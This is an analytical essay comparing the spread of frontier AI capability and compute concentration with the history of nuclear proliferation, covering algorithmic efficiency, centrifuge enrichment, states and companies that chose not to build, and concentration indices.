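The two findings are mostly compatible as accounts of the past but differ as forecasts. Mertens and colleagues warned that frontier progress might slow markedly if growth in training compute slowed. In 2026 Anthropic advanced the frontier with some training runs smaller than outsiders had thought necessary, which favours Kaplan. Mertens and colleagues' broader conclusion, that developers without access to ample compute will fall behind, has held up better.

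Kaplan's evidence is also limited because it covers only one company, which has not published the compute of each model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that new methods have since cut the compute for a model of that level to a third. Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next large model to January 2027, and Nesov expects that model to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If he is right, Anthropic will use the savings to train a stronger model, as the performance effect implies.

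### How fast training gets cheaper

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from threefold to sixtyfold, largely because researchers measure different things. An often cited paper by Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also led, put many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test, and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year.

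MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached a given level with less compute than any before them, and it includes gains from post-training. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends mostly on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model to reach the same level looked like an enormous improvement. The same caution applies to DeepSeek's elevenfold saving over Llama. The high estimate still describes a real effect, because a follower benefits when the leader has been wasteful.

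| Source | What becomes cheaper | Yearly gain | Time to make up a tenfold shortage of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining to a given level | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training to a given MMLU-Pro score, through shared methods only | about 3.5-fold | 22 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a given level on a combined scale | about 6-fold | 15 months |
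| MIRI | Training and post-training to a level someone has already reached | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate that the cost of a given test score falls 13-fold each year does not belong in the table because it concerns running models, not training them. Cheaper chips, smaller models and price competition all contribute to the fall. The estimate is a good guide to how quickly users gain access to a capability, but it is little help in judging who can train a new model.

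At sixfold a year, efficiency alone would leave a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute 15 months behind. Open developers are only about four to ten months behind, so something else must be helping them. Growing budgets are one candidate. If the leader and the follower both quadruple their compute every year, the wait falls to

log 10 ÷ log (6 × 4) ≈ 0.72 years,

or just under nine months. If distillation also cuts the follower's needs by two-thirds, the wait is four to five months. The close match with the measured lags may be luck, since every number in the calculation is uncertain. But it suggests that followers stay close through several things at once, and that one of them is buying more compute every year.

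The fourth premise therefore needs rewording for AI. Cheaper methods let developers match a particular past model with less compute than it required, usually within a year or two, but they have not removed the total compute requirement for keeping up with the best developers.

### The gas centrifuge

Nuclear technology had a similar fall in cost just as the early club was reaching five members. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a thin cylinder, and the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. At a wall speed of 400 metres a second, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is about 10 per cent higher in the centre than at the wall. Gaseous diffusion, the method used at Oak Ridge, raises that ratio by at most 0.43 per cent with each barrier.

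To get from natural uranium to 90 per cent, a plant has to multiply the ratio by about 1,280. By diffusion that takes at least

ln 1,280 ÷ ln 1.0043 ≈ 1,670 steps,

while centrifuges need about 75. One centrifuge handles very little gas, so a plant still needs hundreds or thousands of them side by side. But for the same amount of enrichment, modern machines use about a fiftieth of the electricity.

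The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges and gave up on them. After the war, a Soviet team that included captured German and Austrian scientists developed a simple, reliable centrifuge, which the Soviet Union began using to enrich uranium on an industrial scale in the 1960s. Gernot Zippe, one of the Austrians, returned to the West in 1956 and rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia. In 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their own centrifuge research. The secrecy failed in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a Urenco subcontractor in the Netherlands, took designs from there to Pakistan.

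Centrifuges also made enrichment much easier to hide. Unlike the huge K-25, a centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year fits into an ordinary industrial building and draws roughly a hundred kilowatts. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, which outsiders had not known about even though satellites had watched the site for decades.

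Cheaper enrichment had an access effect for nuclear weapons but almost no performance effect. A bomb needed no more uranium in 1980 than in 1945, so every saving brought newcomers closer to building one. The established powers gained little; the United States, for example, had stopped enriching uranium for weapons in 1964.

Cheaper enrichment made a bomb affordable for many more states than ever built one. India, Pakistan and North Korea have held their first nuclear tests since 1964, and only Pakistan relied on centrifuges for its test, while the other two used plutonium.

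Some AI capabilities also have a fixed threshold, and for those the centrifuge is a better comparison than the race at the frontier. A model that can write a complete cyberattack tool or help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous even if the leaders have a better one. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to reach such abilities first and others to follow as training gets cheaper. In the meantime, the leaders can use their stronger models for defence, such as by finding and repairing software flaws. Pilz and colleagues doubt this will work everywhere, because in biology the attacker may keep the advantage.

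Cheaper training is also harder to detect. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 needed around 3 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure undermines proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that whether it does depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. By his guesses, a model at the level of Fable 5 still takes about 10²⁶ FLOP with the newest methods, which would take V3's cluster more than four years.

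## Those who could join and did not

Several states could have built a nuclear bomb and decided against it, contrary to the fifth premise, that outsiders stay out because they cannot enter. Many Western officials believed that premise in the early 1960s, and so expected far more nuclear powers than ever appeared. Some of the world's richest companies have also paid for access to a frontier AI model rather than train one, but a company can reverse that decision more easily than a state can reverse a decision not to build a bomb.

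### Forecasts of a crowded club

In 1957 American intelligence agencies began writing regular joint estimates of which countries might build a bomb next. In the first, analysts counted up to ten countries with the potential to make at least a few weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). They thought it almost certain that a growing number would have the bomb within a decade, and gave Japan an even chance.

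In the best-known forecast, President Kennedy said at a news conference on 21 March 1963 that he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). A month earlier, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a secret study that listed eight possible newcomers, as Robichaud recounts in Asterisk.

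| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara, February 1963 | Up to eight new nuclear powers by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel | Two: China and Israel |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | Perhaps 10 nuclear powers by 1970 | Six |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | Perhaps 15 or 20 by 1975 | Seven, counting India's test of 1974 |
| Intelligence agencies, June 1963 | No widespread proliferation within ten years | Correct |
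| Intelligence agencies, October 1964 | India likely to decide on a bomb within a few years | India tested a device almost ten years later |

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he was forecasting what would happen without one. That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all tests except those underground. The treaty probably discouraged some governments, but because it still allowed underground tests, it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between his forecast and the outcome.

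The analysts of June 1963 did better because they separated ability from intention. They expected more countries to become able to build a bomb but few to do it. They estimated that a programme making two plutonium bombs a year would cost $140 million to $180 million to set up and $20 million to $30 million a year to run. Even the higher set-up figure was less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's cost, before adjusting for inflation. Modern missiles or bombers would cost much more, but an industrial country could clearly afford a few crude weapons.

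### How Sweden gave up its bomb

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them if it decided to. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, measures it by how long the state would take. He distinguishes latency from self-sufficiency, the ability to eventually build a bomb without foreign help. He notes that no nuclear power has built one without such help, since even the American and Soviet programmes drew on foreign scientists or spies.

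Sweden spent more than twenty years shortening the time it would need to build a bomb. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how the armed forces asked for a study within weeks of Hiroshima. From 1949 a defence research agency worked on weapons while a state-controlled company, AB Atomenergi, worked on reactors that could supply both electricity and plutonium. The company chose heavy-water reactors. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, absorbs so few neutrons that such a reactor can run on natural uranium, which Sweden had in low-grade deposits. Sweden would therefore need neither an enrichment plant nor imported fuel.

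By 1955 the agency's scientists thought a bomb was feasible once they had plutonium, and they planned for 100 small battlefield weapons. At about six kilograms each, as in the Nagasaki bomb, these would have taken 600 kilograms of plutonium. If a tonne of spent fuel contained 300 grams, Sweden would have had to reprocess 2,000 tonnes of it.

Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first favoured the bomb, but his Social Democratic Party was split. In 1956 he persuaded its board to put off the decision. Two years later parliament paid only for research into protecting the country from nuclear attack. The scientists used this money to keep studying weapon designs and costs, so Sweden kept getting closer to a bomb without deciding to build one.

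Support fell during the delay. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes were for a Swedish bomb and 36 per cent against, but by 1965 only 17 per cent were for it and 69 per cent against. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared for its new fighter aircraft. In 1961 Erlander told his foreign minister that the bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable.

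The United States also worked against the programme, partly by cutting the price of enriched uranium. This made light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and need enriched fuel, cheaper to run than heavy-water reactors. Buyers had to promise not to use the fuel for weapons, and weapons-grade plutonium is harder to get from light-water reactors. Sweden also depended on American missile technology. Its commanders came to believe the United States would defend Sweden, although Jonter finds no evidence that Washington ever told them so.

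Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968 as a state without nuclear weapons. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, concludes that Sweden could by then have produced weapons within a few years. It still lacked a reprocessing plant, a secure supply of heavy water and a finished way to deliver a bomb. Sweden could not have built a bomb quickly, but largely because its politicians had kept putting off deciding whether to build one and then chosen cheaper electricity.

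### Canada and West Germany

Canada was close to being able to build a bomb but had little interest in one. During the war it supplied uranium, scientists and plutonium research to the Manhattan Project, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and Nuclear Weapons*. Time's *The Dominion* reports that in the 1940s a Canadian minister, C. D. Howe, told parliament that the country made the explosive material and could build a bomb from it, but that he doubted it would. *Canada's early nuclear policy* (Buckley, 2000) calls the decision not to arm unique among the pioneer atomic powers.

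A Canadian bomb would have added little to the protection Canada already had from the United States. Every enemy of Canada was also an enemy of the United States, which would have had to defend Canada in any war with the Soviet Union. American bombs were at Goose Bay in Labrador as early as 1950, and Canadian forces operated weapons with American warheads from 1963 to 1984.

West Germany had similar protection but still wanted a bomb, or at least the option of one. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, and the United States kept hundreds of thousands of troops there. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) argues that protection alone was not enough, because an ally can never be sure the protection will last. In his account, Washington had to threaten to abandon West Germany militarily if it continued towards a bomb, and promise to stay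 if it stopped. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds this convincing and cites Gerzhoy's figure that 12 of 27 American client states explored or pursued the bomb despite American protection. But he asks how much reassurance is enough. West Germany's interest in the bomb revived when President Johnson dropped a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force, even though American troops were still there. The threats probably worked because West Germany depended heavily on American forces, whereas France, which depended on them less, built a bomb.

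### Ability or motive

Scholars disagree about whether ability or motive better explains who got the bomb. Hymans (2006), in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, divides them into two camps. Realists hold that the bomb is so useful to any threatened state that only a lack of means can delay the state from building one. They would therefore predict that, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states built bombs soon after becoming able to. The other camp, which Hymans calls idealist and largely supports, holds that leaders differ in whether they think a bomb is useful or desirable. On that view, many able states would have abstained even before the treaty.

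Hymans reports that only about a fifth of the states that could have built nuclear weapons did so, and that the gap was already wide in the early decades. Sagan replies that such counts include many states that could not have made the fissile material. In the data behind these counts, a state was listed as having nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and as having explosives and electronics specialists if it made cars. By these measures, North Korea was not capable of building nuclear weapons in 1992, although it had already removed fuel containing plutonium from a reactor.

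A stricter count weakens Hymans's figure but does not reverse his conclusion. Sagan cites a 1977 study by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues that listed nine states without nuclear weapons that had fissile material and could build a bomb within a year: Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden. Seven other states had built or tested a bomb by then. Of the nine, only South Africa went on to build one, so eight of the sixteen states did. That is half, much more than Hymans's fifth, but the other eight could have built a bomb within a year and did not.

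Before 1968 the evidence for realism is better, because few outsiders had separated plutonium in useful amounts. Canada is the clearest exception. India began extracting plutonium in the mid-1960s but waited about a decade to test. But most of the other industrial states could have built the plants they lacked, at roughly the prices American analysts had calculated in 1963. A lack of fissile material explains why Sweden could not have tested a bomb in 1965, but not why it still had no reprocessing plant by then.

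The main weakness of Hymans's approach is that motives are harder to measure than stocks of plutonium. He expects the bomb to appeal most to leaders who see their nation as sharply opposed to an outside enemy and at least its equal. To test this, he scored thirty years of speeches by Australian prime ministers. Of the two who stood out, John Gorton did try to get a bomb, but William McMahon tried to stop him.

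Debs and Monteiro side with neither camp and look at how allies and enemies respond. In their account, summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Advancing the Study of Nuclear (Non)proliferation*, a weak state risks an attack before its bomb is ready, so it needs a protector, who can forbid the bomb. A stronger state can ignore threats but may accept a better security guarantee. This theory fits West Germany's retreat from the bomb better than its original interest in one. Miller points out that it gives West Germany little reason to want a bomb, since the United States faced the same enemy and had promised to fight it.

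The fifth premise therefore fails for the rich industrial states, which were the most likely new members in 1964. It holds better for most other countries, which had neither the industry nor the trained people.

### Companies that bought instead of building

Apple could easily afford to train a frontier model. It spent about $90 billion buying back shares in its 2025 financial year, roughly twice what a year of Anthropic's compute would cost at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Yet the new version of Siri, which Apple presented in June 2026, relies on Google.

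Accounts differ on how far Apple relies on Google. Stan (2026) writes in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that Siri runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini. According to Clubic's *Apple a ses propres modèles d’IA, mais Google fournit la puissance* (2026), Apple designed five models itself, but trains its cloud model on Gemini's outputs and runs it on Nvidia chips at Google. MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation* reports that Apple executives told reporters Siri does not use the Gemini app or the systems that serve Google's own customers. Apple thus still trains models, but it distills Gemini with Google's permission and so buys the most expensive part of the work from a frontier developer.

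Buying AI from another company is also cheap. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year, while Anthropic's compute cost nearly ten times as much in a single quarter of 2026. The drawback is that the buyer depends on its supplier. Olson (2026) warns in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that the arrangement gives a competitor leverage over Apple.

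Microsoft and Amazon also relied on partners, although both owned enormous numbers of chips. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and built its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models. Their contract restricted Microsoft from pursuing human-level AI on its own until they renegotiated it in October 2025. By then Microsoft was testing MAI-1-preview, a model it had trained on about 15,000 H100s. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and used Claude in its Alexa assistant, while its own models were well behind the best. By December 2026 its Ergo model was within six months of the leading models. Both companies could have entered years earlier, and they moved towards the frontier once they decided to.

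Three start-ups moved away from training their own large models in 2024. In March, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid a reported $650 million, mainly to license its models. Twelve days earlier, Inflection had announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40 per cent of the training compute. Inflection then turned to selling AI services to businesses. In June, Amazon hired the head of Adept and much of his team. Adept said that training its own large models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. In August, Google rehired the two founders of Character.AI, which made chatbots that play characters, and paid a reported $2.7 billion for a licence. Character.AI then relied more on other developers' models. None of the three is among the seventeen or so companies that can train a large model from scratch.

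These cases support the fifth premise better than Apple's, because the start-ups had the skill but could not count on enough money. But much of their talent stayed in the field. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection took charge of Microsoft's AI division, which trained MAI-1-preview, and David Luan of Adept set up a research laboratory at Amazon. The start-ups' retreat therefore helped two much richer companies enter.

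### What it costs to stay out

A company has a financial reason to train its own model if

extra income + rent saved > cost of training and research.

If Apple had to spend $40 billion a year to match Anthropic's compute and saved $1 billion in payments to Google, it would need at least $39 billion a year in extra income. If it spent a tenth as much to follow the leaders, it would need only $3 billion a year, but its model would be worse than the one it could rent. These rough figures suggest why a rich company might enter a few months behind the leaders or not at all.

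A state earned no income from a bomb to offset its cost. A bomb could bring security and prestige, but it could also provoke enemies and alienate allies. Robichaud emphasises that American and Soviet protection often depended on a state giving up its nuclear ambitions, and that states which continued risked sanctions or air strikes. These pressures kept the number of nuclear powers down. An American company that trains a frontier model faces no comparable penalty. The prospect of revenue attracts new developers, but others have a reason to stay out because they can rent good models cheaply.

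A new nuclear power gives its rivals a reason to build nuclear weapons too. American analysts expected India to follow China, and Pakistan to follow India. A new AI developer, by contrast, usually makes entry less attractive to other companies, because it lowers prices and gives them another supplier to rent models from. If Google raised its price, Apple could turn to Anthropic or OpenAI. Each additional supplier reduces the others' leverage and weakens Apple's reason to train a frontier model of its own.

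However, a company can reverse a decision to stay out more easily than a country can. Sweden and West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both relied on American military help that Washington could have withdrawn if they broke it. To start developing frontier AI, Apple would need only a new budget and, probably, a year or two to get the chips.

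## Whether concentration is rising or falling

The nuclear club grew from two members to five between 1950 and 1964, but the United States still owned about 85 per cent of the warheads in 1964. AI computing power is probably becoming more concentrated in one country and among a few owners. However, the leading American developers are much closer to one another in compute than the five nuclear powers were in weapons. The best open-weight models also probably gained on the closed ones in the second half of 2026.

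These trends can coexist because the number of members, their shares and their lag behind the leader can change independently. A newcomer with a tiny share increases the number of members but hardly changes the shares of the others. A follower can halve its lag without taking any customers from the leader.

The effective number combines membership and shares in one figure. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. For two holders with half each, and then for a 90–10 split, it comes to

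1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2

1 ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.2.

Both groups have two members, but the second is close to a monopoly. If the largest holder has a share s, the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ s², however many small holders there are. Competition authorities use the sum of the squared shares, known as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market is highly concentrated if this sum is above 0.18, which corresponds to an effective number below 5.6.

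### Warheads from 1950 to 1964

*Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, uses yearly inventories by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who spent decades estimating the size of nuclear arsenals. The table gives each state's warhead count and share of the total.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
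| 1950 | 369 (98.7%) | 5 (1.3%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 1955 | 3,057 (93.6%) | 200 (6.1%) | 10 (0.3%) | 0 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 1960 | 20,434 (92.6%) | 1,605 (7.3%) | 30 (0.1%) | 0 | 0 | 1.16 |
| 1964 | 31,056 (84.9%) | 5,221 (14.3%) | 310 (0.8%) | 4 (0.01%) | 1 (0.003%) | 1.35 |

Nearly all the increase in the effective number came from the growth of the Soviet arsenal. Without Britain, France and China, the figure for 1964 would be 1.33 instead of 1.35.

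The Soviet lag grew over the same years. In 1950 the Soviet Union had about as many warheads as the United States had at the end of 1945, so it was five years behind. In 1964 it had 5,221 warheads, a total the United States had reached in 1957, more than seven years earlier. The Soviet share rose tenfold while the lag grew because the United States had built most of its arsenal in a few years in the late 1950s and then slowed down.

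Better data hardly change the result. The American figures in the table are estimates. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives an official count of 29,463 for 1964, which makes the effective number 1.37. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, raised their estimate of Britain's 1970s peak to about 500 warheads. If Britain already had that many in 1964, the effective number would be 1.36.

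Concentration fell much further after 1964, though not because of new members. According to the CNDP table, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in 1978, when the effective number for the five states was 2.1. Several more states have built nuclear weapons since 1964, but they have too few to affect the figure much. Kristensen and Norris attribute 97 per cent of the roughly 125,000 warheads built worldwide by 2013 to the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia.

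Warhead shares understate how much the club changed, because a state with a small arsenal can deter one with a large arsenal. An attacker has to consider the cities it might lose, so the first few dozen warheads that can reach them matter far more than the ten-thousandth. Kristensen and Norris judged in 2013 that every nuclear state, with the possible exception of North Korea, could inflict enormous destruction.

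A rough adjustment for this counts the square root of each arsenal, so that a state with four times as many warheads counts only twice as much. The effective number then rises from 1.2 in 1950 to 2.0 in 1964. The square root is an arbitrary choice and still gives China almost no weight, but it shows that the five states differed less in the damage they could threaten than in the number of warheads they had.

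### Computing power by country

The United States has a smaller share of AI compute than it had of warheads in 1964, but its share seems to be rising. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate from October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Taiwanese news service SunMedia reports that the American share was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The 72 per cent estimate relies on customs records, which cover the trade well because companies in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, according to SunMedia.

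The other 18 per cent of the compute since 2022 went to other countries, and how it was divided among them has little effect on the effective number. That number would be 1.8 if one country had all of the 18 per cent and 1.9 if many countries each had a little. The same method gives 1.5 to 1.6 for the first half of 2026.

The rise is steeper than it looks, because the total since 2022 already includes the latest half-year. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, chips from the latest six months make up about 45 per cent of the total, so the American share before 2026 must have averaged

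(72 − 0.45 × 78) ÷ 0.55 ≈ 67 per cent.

However, SunMedia notes that Epoch AI had earlier put the American share of world capacity at about 75 per cent at the end of 2025. Estimates from the two methods differ by about as much as the trend, so a rising American share is likely but not certain.

China has a smaller share of the world's AI compute than of its AI chips. It has about 18 per cent of the chips, according to SunMedia, and a simple calculation implies that the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. Export controls and reliance on weaker chip models both contribute to this gap.

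Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the evidence comes from customs records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would be about a million H100s, within Epoch AI's range.

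Stanford HAI puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so even if the customs-based estimate missed all 660,000, adding them would raise China's share only from 10 to about 13 per cent.

A chip's location is also a poor guide to who uses it. Chinese companies rent compute abroad, which Epoch AI leaves out of its smuggling estimates. American companies own data centres abroad, and the planned campus in the United Arab Emirates could lower the share of compute located in the United States while increasing the amount American companies control.

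A narrower measure counts only the compute used to train notable models. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* adds up Epoch AI's estimates for each year and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it. Epoch's database covers only some models, and its estimates for closed ones are often uncertain. Still, the result is consistent with there being no frontier developer in any other country.

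The American lead over China in new chips is likely to grow for at least a year or two. Huawei already produces only a tiny fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does, and Epoch AI expects that fraction to fall to perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

### Owners and users of chips

Companies divide compute much more evenly than countries do. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google has by far the largest share, about 25 per cent, and most of its compute comes from chips of its own design, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports. If the other four had equal shares and everyone else had very small ones, the effective number would be

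1 ÷ (0.25² + 4 × 0.115²) ≈ 8.7.

The true figure is lower, because the other four are not equal and some of the remaining owners are fairly large.

The data behind this trend have several weaknesses. Epoch AI began tracking Google's own chips only in 2023, so it starts the comparison in 2024. It counts chips when the manufacturer records the sale, which may be months before they run in a data centre. It also measures chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which differs from their speed on a real task. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the figures leave out smuggled chips, and a significant minority of the total belongs to unidentified "other" owners. These weaknesses are unlikely to reverse a rise of eight percentage points, but the series covers less than two years and ends in 2025.

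More importantly, the owners of chips are often not their users. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the ownership figures, although they were two of the three largest users among frontier developers at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, but in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI doubts that their frontier laboratories use even half of it.

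The effective number for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI was 4.5 at the end of 2025, close to the maximum of five, based on Epoch AI's middle estimates of the compute they were using. The nuclear club also had five members in 1964, but its effective number was 1.35. No AI developer's share of compute is close to the American share of warheads in 1964, even when all the smaller developers are excluded from the total.

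OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading independent developers, are probably becoming more equal, because Anthropic started with less compute and has been increasing its spending faster.

| Stage | Largest holder | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing leading AI chips | TSMC, almost all | close to 1 |
| Designing chips, by compute | Nvidia, over 60% | below 2.8 |
| Acquiring compute since 2022, by country | United States, 72% | 1.8 to 1.9 |
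| Owning compute, late 2025 | Google, about 25% | below 8.7 |
| Using compute, five American developers, late 2025 | OpenAI, 28% of the group's total | 4.5 |

Concentration is thus highest in manufacturing, where Stanford HAI finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. A competition authority that looked only at frontier developers would miss this, because TSMC does not train models. If its factories stopped, all five developers would lose their supply of new chips at once.

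### Who sells models to American companies

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated that three providers hold about 88 per cent of production API use by American enterprises, with Anthropic at 40 per cent, OpenAI at 27 per cent and Google at 21 per cent. An API is a connection through which a company's own software sends requests to a model. The widely repeated estimate comes from a November 2025 survey of 495 people responsible for AI at American companies. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic.

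Menlo's figures for 2023 were 50 per cent for OpenAI, 12 per cent for Anthropic and 7 per cent for Google. Their combined share rose from 69 per cent in 2023 to 88 per cent in 2025, but OpenAI lost its lead and the three became more equal. These changes roughly cancelled out in the effective number of providers, which was between 2.7 and 3.7 in 2023, depending on how the smaller providers divided the rest, and between 3.4 and 3.6 in 2025.

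Menlo reports that open-weight models' share of enterprise use also fell, from 19 per cent in 2024 to 11 per cent in 2025, although they were never more than about a year behind the best closed models in those years. A short lag evidently does not guarantee many customers, at least among large American companies, some of which avoid Chinese models for legal or security reasons.

Menlo describes the three companies' separate shares as shares of spending, and their total as a share of use. The difference matters when prices differ. If the remaining providers charged a tenth as much per token, 12 per cent of the spending would pay for

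(12 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (12 ÷ 0.1 + 88) ≈ 58 per cent

of the tokens. The survey also leaves out consumers, companies in other countries and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own chips. It is more than a year old, and it predates Kimi K3 and the other open-weight models of 2026. The 88 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate of what large American companies spent in late 2025, but says little about who uses AI worldwide.

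### Economies of scale

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards a natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than two or more could. Because research and training are fixed costs, a company with more users has lower costs per user. A general-purpose model can also serve many industries, which spreads those costs further.

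According to its accounts, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on compute for research and training in the first half of 2026, and at most about $3 billion on compute for serving customers. At the upper figure, two such companies would spend about $18 billion in half a year. One company serving the customers of both would spend about $12 billion, a third less, because it would pay for research and training only once.

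In practice, serving twice as many customers might cost more than twice as much. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic paid far higher prices when it needed extra capacity quickly in the third quarter. In a natural monopoly, the dominant company must be able to expand cheaply, as a water company can by connecting one more house to its pipes. Customers also have reasons to pay for more than one supplier, as the cut-off of June 2026 showed. If two companies do separate research, one may find a method that the other missed.

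Another difficulty is that the cost of research is not really fixed. Developers choose how much to spend, and they spend more when the market grows. The economist John Sutton showed in 1991 that this can keep the number of companies small even in a large market. If companies can attract customers by spending more on quality, the leaders raise their spending and newcomers find entry as hard as before. Sutton's theory predicts a few large companies rather than one, which fits the AI industry of 2026 better than a natural monopoly does. Korinek and Vipra themselves described competition among the leaders as fierce in a later paper.

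### Diminishing returns to compute

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson expect the opposite outcome. Their argument starts from the fact that each further increase in compute improves a model's predictions by less. Pretraining loss roughly follows

loss = floor + A × compute^(−α),

where the floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and A and α are constants.

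If α is 0.15, about the value implied by a 2022 DeepMind study, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 1.41 times as far above the floor. If the leader is 0.40 above the floor, the follower is 0.57 above it, a gap of 0.17. Once both have a thousand times as much compute, the leader is 0.14 above the floor and the follower 0.20, so the gap shrinks to 0.06.

The argument holds even if the follower does not keep pace. Even a leader with unlimited compute could not go below the floor, so its lead can never exceed the follower's distance from the floor. That distance keeps shrinking because cheaper chips and better methods give even a developer on a constant budget more effective compute every year. Stanford HAI provides some empirical support, reporting that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because its developers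 had selected and cleaned the training data well.

The main objection is that a small difference in loss can make a large difference to users. On a 500-step task where any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in less than 1 per cent of attempts, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time succeeds in 61 per cent. Customers who want long tasks done would pay far more for the second model.

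The theory also covers only the prediction of text from a fixed source. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Sonnet with almost no change in pretraining loss. These gains must also slow eventually on any task with a maximum score, but nobody knows where the limit is for open-ended work such as research.

Thompson also co-wrote the study that attributed 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. The two findings are compatible, since compute may have driven those differences until 2025 and may matter less in future. The theory does not predict when this change would happen, and a convergence that takes fifteen years would not help a company that has to raise money in 2027.

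### AI that speeds up AI research

A leading AI developer might extend its lead by using its models to help build their successors. Better models improve the research that produces the next ones, while competitors have to work with weaker models. If this feedback were strong enough, a lead of a few months could become permanent.

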